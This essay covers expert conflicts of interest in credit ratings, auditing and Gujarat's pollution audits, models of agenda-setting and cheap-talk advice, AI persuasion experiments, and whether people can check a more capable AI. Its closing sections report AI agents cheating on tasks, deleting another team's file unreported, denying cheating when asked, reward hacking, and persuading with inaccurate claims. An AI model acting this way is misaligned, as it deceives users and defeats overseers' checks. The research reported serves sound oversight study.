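Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Then Fitch, a smaller agency, grew by merging with and buying others. In the median industry, its share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

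Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies, S&P and Moody's, gave higher ratings, and investors could infer less about a bond's market value from them. The ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one estimate for S&P, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

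Rating shopping cannot explain this result, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays. Becker and Milbourn think instead that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring. They add that agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature, so investors discover mistakes slowly.

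Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were going to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, for example by using each industry's 1995 figures to predict Fitch's later share. But in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. They concluded that competition had not inflated ratings.

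Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. HKUST (2023) summarised research in which S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose after a Japanese rival won recognition from American regulators. Worldwide, agencies with more market power tended to give stricter ratings, though strict ratings are not necessarily accurate. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did so. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which insurers' ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with the only established agency rating them. Adding a second agency may do more good than adding a third.

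### Mortgage securities before 2008

Shopping for ratings was much easier with mortgage securities. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments in slices, with the lowest slices absorbing losses first. The top slice could earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. Agencies can rate an ordinary company from its public accounts, but a bank could withhold the details of a loan pool from an agency whose verdict it disliked. The bank typically paid an agency only if the agency issued the rating.

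A few banks also controlled most of the business. In a sample of risky mortgage deals that American regulators examined, twelve banks arranged 80 per cent of the deals, so an agency that offended one bank stood to lose much more than one fee. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In April 2007 an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in an e-mail that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

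The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. This was partly due to bad forecasting, since the agencies' models greatly underestimated the effect of a nationwide fall in house prices. But Bolton and colleagues cite research showing that agencies often adjusted their models' results before settling on a rating, and that these adjustments tended to raise it. They also cite research that found mortgage ratings were least accurate at the peak of the boom, as Bolton and colleagues' own model predicts. Fitch was already well established in this market, so nobody can compare ratings before and after its arrival.

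In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their work up front. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, upfront fees remove the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but do not stop issuers from hiding bad ones, so regulators would also have to make agencies publish every rating. An agency sure of its fee might do careless work, so someone would have to check its methods.

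### Enron and the end of Arthur Andersen

Auditors face a similar conflict of interest, because the company they examine pays them. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that used partnerships to hide debts and overstate its profits. When one of Andersen's specialists objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

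Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from offending a client. But the partners in Houston depended heavily on Enron. They would bear much of the loss if Enron left, but would share the damage to the firm's name with tens of thousands of colleagues. The reputation formula treats an expert as one person, but a large firm's reputation may not restrain an employee who is tempted to cheat.

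Earlier scandals had done Andersen little harm. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company that had overstated its profits, and most of its clients stayed. After Enron they left in large numbers, especially once prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002 with obstructing justice by destroying documents. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. It is hard to tell how much of Andersen's collapse was due to clients' loss of trust and how much to the prosecution.

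Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and can fine the auditors of public companies. Congress also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the American stock market regulator wanted a rule requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt one. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

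Andersen's collapse left four large firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit nearly all of America's largest public companies. A large company that wants a new auditor may find that one or two of the other three are ineligible because they sell it consulting. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million instead of taking it to trial, partly because another collapse would have left only three firms. The economy's dependence on the four firms helps protect them from the kind of prosecution that destroyed Andersen.

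The four firms' inspection results have nevertheless improved. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of their audits that it inspected in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024. A serious deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported better results for the six largest firms in August. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) described continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. Congress had not increased the number of large auditors, so inspection is a more likely cause than competition.

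Inspection results are also an imperfect measure. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Future results may also be hard to compare with past ones, because the PCAOB's chair plans to revamp the inspections, as *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June.

### The Gujarat experiment

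For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment with factories there was similar to randomly assigning auditors to America's largest companies, which nobody has done. Since 1996 a court order had required certain highly polluting plants in Gujarat to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure the plant's emissions and report to the regulator.

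The scheme's rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off those who filed false reports. Dozens of audit firms competed fiercely on price. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480, although measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements they reported.

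The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
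- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The rest received 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. These auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

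| | Plants chose and paid auditors | Researchers assigned and paid auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the researchers had assigned them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

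About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because plants that were only slightly over had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

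Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and back-checks alone would not stop plants from seeking out lenient auditors. They tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but those figures depend on strong assumptions. The engineers might have started colluding with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

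Financial audits would need a different design, since an auditor may take a year or more to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time. In every market they knew of, the party being audited hired the auditor directly.

### Who has to be able to leave

Competition keeps experts honest when the client who can switch experts wants the truth and can eventually recognise it. Gujarat's plants could replace their auditors at any time, but they wanted favourable reports, so their freedom to choose made the auditors less honest. The regulator wanted the truth but could not choose the auditors. The experiment gave that choice to outsiders who wanted accurate readings, along with a way to check the readings.

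Stock analysts come closer to meeting both conditions. The big investors who use their forecasts pay for them indirectly, and many prove right or wrong within months. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition among these analysts beneficial, and they mention both differences from credit ratings as possible reasons. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

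A client who wants the truth also needs a way to recognise it. A Swiss dental patient chooses his own dentist and does not want a needless filling, but if he cannot tell that a filling was needless, he may thank the dentist and recommend her to his friends. Someone else can check for him, as the college engineers did for Gujarat's regulator. They could catch a false reading because they knew how to take the same measurement.

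## How do advisers gain influence without formal authority?

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, an adviser can steer a decision without reporting anything false or doing poor work. She can choose which options her client considers, control what he knows about them, or change what he wants. The five safeguards punish bad service, so they may fail to catch an adviser who serves her client well but still decides the outcome.

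### Choosing the options

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, complained that researchers looked for power only in the decisions people made. They used the term *nondecision-making* for the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, a council may vote freely on ten road schemes but never consider a railway because its engineers made sure nobody proposed one.

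They also warned against inferring power from a record of success. A president who sends Congress only bills it is likely to pass may win every vote without having any power over Congress. Similarly, a client may accept every recommendation because the adviser runs his affairs, or because the adviser has learned to recommend what he likes.

An adviser can also defer to her client's wishes and still get most of what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a referendum in which only one official, such as a school superintendent, may propose a budget. If voters reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what voters want.

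Suppose that the deciding voter's ideal budget is 50 and that she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is 20, rejecting the proposal would leave her 30 away from her ideal, so she accepts anything up to 80. An official who wants 100 therefore proposes 80 and wins. As long as the fallback is below her ideal,

highest acceptable budget = 2 × ideal − fallback.

| Fallback | Highest budget the voter accepts | Proposal by an official who wants 100 |
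|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The voter makes the final decision and knows exactly what she is approving, but a budget of 80 leaves her no better off than the fallback would. To get this result, the official needs a bad fallback and the sole right to make proposals. If rivals could make proposals too, one could offer 70 and another 60, until somebody offered 50.

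Rules that seem strict can help officials. Romer and Rosenthal warned that making agencies justify their whole budget from zero could strengthen agencies that legislators would never close. They also gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one.

A client is legally free to choose an option that isn't on his adviser's shortlist, but he can only ask about options he has thought of. His ignorance can therefore give the adviser much the same monopoly that the law gave the superintendent.

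### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school budget votes provided a test of this model. Districts needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, based partly on their 1916 spending. In many districts, that limit was too low to keep the schools open. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open if voters rejected its budget. Officials in districts that would have had slightly less than that proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than officials in districts that would have had slightly more.

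Sixty-nine of the districts passed their budgets at the first attempt, and first votes averaged only about 53 per cent in favour. One would expect votes this close if officials were asking for nearly as much as voters would accept. However, above the threshold, proposals rose slightly as the fallback rose, whereas the simple model predicts that they fall. Uncertainty about who would vote may explain this. Rosenthal himself later wrote that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

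A change in Oregon law provided a better test. From 1987 to 1990, the state set the fallback at no less than the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use a bad fallback to win approval for large budgets. Voters could benefit without learning anything about running schools.

Not every official used the advantage. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) studied 544 districts in New York State. Officials in large districts seemed to seek the biggest budgets they could get, while those in small districts proposed budgets closer to what the typical voter wanted.

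### Troops for Afghanistan

President Barack Obama faced a similar problem in 2009 when deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. His commander there, General Stanley McChrystal, offered him options of roughly 10,000, 40,000 and 85,000. The largest was unrealistic, and it made 40,000 look moderate. According to the journalist Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), Obama complained that the military had really given him only one option. Vice-President Joe Biden and General James Cartwright, the country's second most senior officer, developed an alternative of about 20,000 over the objections of Cartwright's superior, Admiral Michael Mullen.

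Obama sent 30,000 troops and announced that they would begin to leave in July 2011. It is hard to know how much the original list influenced him, since he might have chosen a similar number anyway. Robert Gates, his defence secretary, later denied that the military had planned to limit Obama's choices. Unlike most clients, Obama could see that the list was lopsided, and he had another general who could draw up a serious alternative.

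### Controlling the information

Oregon's officials also benefited from voters' ignorance of state aid. The state gave districts an average of $229 per pupil, but people voted as if this money did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimated that officials raised proposed spending by about 30 per cent by adding the aid to their budgets instead of cutting local taxes.

Those voters could have looked up the figures. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a harder case, in which the client cannot check the adviser's claims. Suppose a town needs a flood wall, and the right height is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The engineer knows the right height but wants the wall to be 0.05 higher, and the town knows about this bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the wall's height and the height that side wants.

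The engineer cannot credibly report an exact height. If the town believed him, he would add 0.05. The town would then learn to subtract 0.05, and he would add more. But he can credibly use rough categories:

- "Low" means below 0.13, and the town builds to 0.07.
- "Medium" means 0.13 to 0.47, and the town builds to 0.30.
- "High" means above 0.47, and the town builds to 0.73.

If the right height is 0.40, the engineer wants 0.45. He says "medium", because 0.30 is closer to that than 0.73 is. For him to be honest at every boundary, each category must be wider than the one below it by four times his bias. The extra widths alone must fit on the scale, so *N* categories are possible only if

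2*N*(*N* − 1) × bias < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so he can use at most three. With a bias of 0.25, it is already 1 for two categories, so nothing he says can inform the town.

The town corrects for the adviser's bias, so the wall is the right height on average, but it is often much too high or too low. The town might do better to let him decide. The table compares the typical error (root mean square) in each case.

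| Engineer's bias | Most categories he can use | Typical error if the town decides | Error if the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Unless the bias is very large, the town does better by letting the engineer decide than by asking for advice. Weber's political dilettante may have had equally good reasons to leave matters to his officials. If the town did not suspect any bias, it would follow the engineer's advice and build the wall 0.05 too high without choosing to let the engineer decide.

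### Why good advisers end up deciding

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser decides more often when the client puts less effort into informing himself. The client gains *B*(1 − *eα*) from being informed, where *B* is the value of his best option, *e* is the chance that the adviser is informed, and *α* measures how far their aims agree. This gain shrinks as the adviser becomes more likely to be informed, so the client has less reason to make the effort.

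If informing himself with probability *E* reduces his payoff by *BE*²/2, his best choice is *E* = 1 − *eα*. For *α* = 0.95, the results are as follows.

| Adviser is informed | Client informs himself | Adviser's choice prevails | Client's benefit after costs (ideal = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 24% | 61 |
| 90% | 15% | 77% | 87 |
| 99% | 6% | 93% | 94 |

As the adviser gets better, the client benefits more and decides less. He has nothing to sue over and no reason to leave, but he also has more to lose if her aims change. If *α* fell to 0.5 and he did not notice, his benefit in the last row would fall from 94 to about 52.

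In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should weigh a more reliable AI's verdict together with their own reasons rather than let it replace their reasoning. One argument for replacement is that mixing in a worse judgement makes the result less accurate. Lange would still have people defer by default, except when a question lies outside the AI's tested field, the AI has shown systematic errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or they know something the AI probably missed. He also points out that an AI gives few of the signs that betray an unreliable human expert, such as hesitation.

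When the adviser is far more accurate than the client, weighing their judgements together may differ little from simply deferring to the adviser. Suppose that neither is biased, their errors are unrelated, and the client's errors are typically ten times as large as the adviser's. The most accurate weighted average then gives the client's judgement a weight of about 1 per cent. Lange's exceptions protect the client better, but only if somebody can tell when they apply.

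### Changing what the client wants

An adviser who changes what her client wants does not have to overcome any resistance. The political theorist Steven Lukes (1974), in *Power*, suggested that shaping other people's desires might be "the supreme exercise of power". Bachrach and Baratz had looked for conflict, or at least for grievances that never reached the political agenda. Lukes argued that power is most effective when it prevents grievances from arising. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for cases where weaker people change their own values so that giving in hurts less. Lukes's concern is that the stronger party may cause such a change.

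Lukes defined power as affecting people in ways contrary to their interests, so someone has to decide what those interests are. The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that outsiders should not decide which events that never happened were important to a community. Lukes answered that researchers can investigate what people would otherwise have thought or done, and how someone prevented it. He cited Matthew Crenson's study of two similar, equally polluted steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, where US Steel dominated, waited until 1962. East Chicago suggests what Gary might have done without US Steel's dominance, but Gary also had a strong party organisation, and comparing two cities cannot separate the two influences.

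Good advice can change what people want. A doctor who persuades a smoker to quit has changed his desires, and he will probably be grateful. Lukes was torn over whether rational persuasion like this counts as power, because the doctor causes the change but the smoker accepts her reasons for himself. Lukes proposed that people should identify their own real interests, with some independence from whoever may be influencing them. The smoker can do this by talking to other doctors and to people who have quit. It would be much harder for someone whose AI servant had supplied most of his evidence and also advised his friends. Even if he later approved of the advice, that would not settle whether it served his real interests, since the AI might have shaped the standards he used to judge it.

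### AI as a persuader

Randomised experiments provide the comparison Lukes wanted, between people who talk to a persuader and similar people who do not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people in Britain rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

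The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. In another experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

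Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot covertly tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

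| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged economic topics. Low exposure does not explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who saw the arguments because of the experiment. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

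Users were slightly more likely to say that the covert chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They did not use it detectably less during the study, but a company that tried harder to persuade users might lose customers. This is some evidence that the risk of losing users can restrain clumsy manipulation.

The contrast is good evidence that slipping arguments into everyday conversations changes few minds. But the contrast overstates the difference between covert and open persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many participants had seen the covert arguments days or weeks earlier. The chatbot was also deliberately instructed to be restrained, and a company could train a more persuasive model. However, the researchers chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change, so covert persuasion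 might do even less in a heated election.

People rarely ask chatbots how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 per cent of its American conversations in one week of September 2026. But people who relied on an AI servant would ask it what to do all the time, so it would have frequent chances to influence them. Their conversations would be more like the open ones in the experiment, except that they would expect advice rather than an argument against their views.

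Neither team studied an AI that chose its users' options or withheld facts from them. The covert chatbot had to add sentences that users might find suspicious, while a chatbot could leave a good option off a list without adding anything.

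## Could people judge the work of an AI far more capable than they are?

Liability, reputation, licensing and exit all depend on someone being able to tell good work from bad. If an adviser leaves a good treatment off the list, her patient can sue, complain or go elsewhere only if somebody notices. In the reputation formula, *q* is the chance that clients discover cheating. If a wide capability gap reduced *q* to zero, an expert would have no reputational reason to be honest, however valuable her reputation was.

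How far *q* would fall depends on the task. Some tasks are *checkable*, meaning that testing an answer is much easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to work out which two primes multiply to 8,051, but could quickly confirm that 83 × 97 does. Other tasks are *slow*, meaning that their results arrive years later or mix with so many other influences that nobody can tell what the work contributed, as with a pension reform. Others are *contested*, meaning that people disagree about what counts as good work, as when a health service decides which treatments to stop funding. A spinal operation can involve all three. A colleague can check whether the surgeon fused the right vertebrae, it may take years to learn whether the pain stays away, and patients differ about how much pain relief is worth a stiff back.

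In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the falling cost of having an AI do a task with the cost of having a person check it, which stays high because human time is limited. They point out that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produced work that people could check in seconds. They expect firms to give AI longer tasks without properly checking the results, because the firms keep the savings while others bear much of the risk.

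### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the field where people are best able to judge the work of a more capable AI. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*, an internal OpenAI model solved ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts, along with proofs in the language Lean. In Lean, an author writes out the theorem and every step of the proof formally, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Authors can mark a step as unproven with the word "sorry", and OpenAI's files contained no such marks.

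The checking program needs no insight, and a brilliant author has no more influence over it than a dull one. People can therefore confirm a result that none of them could have found. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise.

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If someone typed this into Lean and forgot the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would refute it, and Lean would rightly accept the refutation. Lean also has conventions that surprise newcomers, such as treating 3 − 5 as 0 when working with counting numbers. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a correct Lean proof of a problem posed by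 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians then pointed out that the proof settled an easier version of the problem than the one Erdős and others had published earlier.

A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so experts can check the statement if they understand the definitions. This kind of checking is harder outside mathematics. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification may run to hundreds of pages, and nobody knows how to express a requirement like "acts in the patient's interests" in a formal language such as Lean.

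Mathematicians also want more than correct answers. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But in the past, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true statements too quickly for anyone to do this.

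Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that some human proofs already exceed what one person can absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages. But the mathematicians who wrote them understood their own parts. People who could verify every answer without understanding any of them would need the AI to tell them which questions to ask next. They would be much like Oregon's voters, who could only accept or reject what officials proposed.

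### Results that arrive late

Statistics let people judge some slow work without understanding how to do it. Suppose 2 per cent of patients normally die after a certain heart operation, but 4 per cent of one surgeon's patients do. A hospital would need about 400 of that surgeon's cases, perhaps two years' work, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference while wrongly accusing one normal surgeon in twenty. New York State has published death rates for individual heart surgeons since the early 1990s, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Deaths fell, but David Dranove and three colleagues found in 2003 that such reports also led surgeons and hospitals to favour healthier patients.

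An AI servant could be easier to judge this way than any surgeon. A model that advised thousands of heart patients a day would produce 400 cases within hours, and a health service could follow its advice for a random half of them and compare the results. The people running the trial would not need to understand the advice, but they would need an outcome they could measure and enough time to measure it. Measuring a treatment's effect after twenty years takes twenty years, and by then the model would be long obsolete. A trial also shows what will happen afterwards only if the AI keeps behaving as it did during the trial. And a government decides whether to sign a particular treaty only once, so this kind of trial could not test an AI's advice on that decision.

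Evaluators who study AI companies already struggle with slow, confounded results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. Its study suggested that progress might be twice as fast, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had access to confidential evidence, but it acknowledged in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

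### Work without an agreed standard

People still think poorly of AI's judgement on some contested tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff had models design new tests of AI and found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chandra and colleagues report that when they asked agents to suggest new physics problems, the agents concentrated on details that physicists might find uninteresting.

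These verdicts are probably right for now. But a judge may see no merit in a proposal either because it is poor or because she does not understand it, and no proof can settle which. If the gap in ability between people and an AI became wide enough, their low opinion of its taste would be weak evidence that its taste was poor.

Some contested questions depend on what people value rather than on ability. If a treatment offers two more months of life, mostly in hospital, a more capable AI adviser can predict more accurately what those months will be like, but that does not give it a better claim to decide whether they are worth having. The patient can judge that for herself, as long as the adviser has not shaped the standards she uses.

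### When the answer key is wrong

People can fall behind an AI they are judging even when its answers can be checked. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, with answers that nobody could guess. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several of these answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

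The specialists were still competent judges, because they could find their own mistakes when a disagreement made them recheck their working. They would have been poor judges if they had just trusted the answer key. Suppose a key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions, the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer.

| AI's mistakes per 1,000 questions | Answers that differ from the key | Share of those in which the AI is wrong |
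|---|---|---|
| 200 | 232 | 86% |
| 50 | 88 | 57% |
| 10 | 50 | 20% |
| 1 | 41 | 2% |

When a weak model disagrees with an answer key, the model is usually wrong, but once a model is nearly perfect, most disagreements come from errors in the key. If a court or licensing board judged such a model with the same error rate as the key, most of the work it punished would be good. A developer who trained the model to agree with the key would be teaching it mistakes.

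Unsolved problems have no answer key. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) covers 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics and uses AI models to grade the answers. The paper acknowledges that the graders may share errors, so agreement among them does not show how often they are wrong.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their capabilities are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a security test. At scores this high, neither test can distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

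METR instead estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need. But everyone who tries some of the tasks fails, so METR has to estimate how long people would need. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change their rate of growth. The choice of tasks may matter more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own work.

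### How often AI agents cheat

People also need to know whether an AI did the work honestly. Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing its own safety tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

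| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

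The range shows that developers can do a great deal to reduce cheating, and the most capable models are not the worst. Even so, an agent that cheated in 0.8 per cent of tasks would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks. Everyday tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios. However, testers can count only the cheating they recognise. They knew that another team needed the deleted file, but they might not recognise a breach in work they could not follow.

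Asking an AI whether it cheated is not a reliable way to check its work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The rule for accepting work also matters. In an experiment described in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), researchers told agents that they would accept any work that passed the visible tests, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round.

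Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. He therefore builds tasks with a known shortcut, so a program can detect whether an agent took it. The researchers who sent Swiss dentists a patient with one small cavity used the same idea. This method works as long as the tester knows in advance what honest work would look like.

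### Helping a weaker judge

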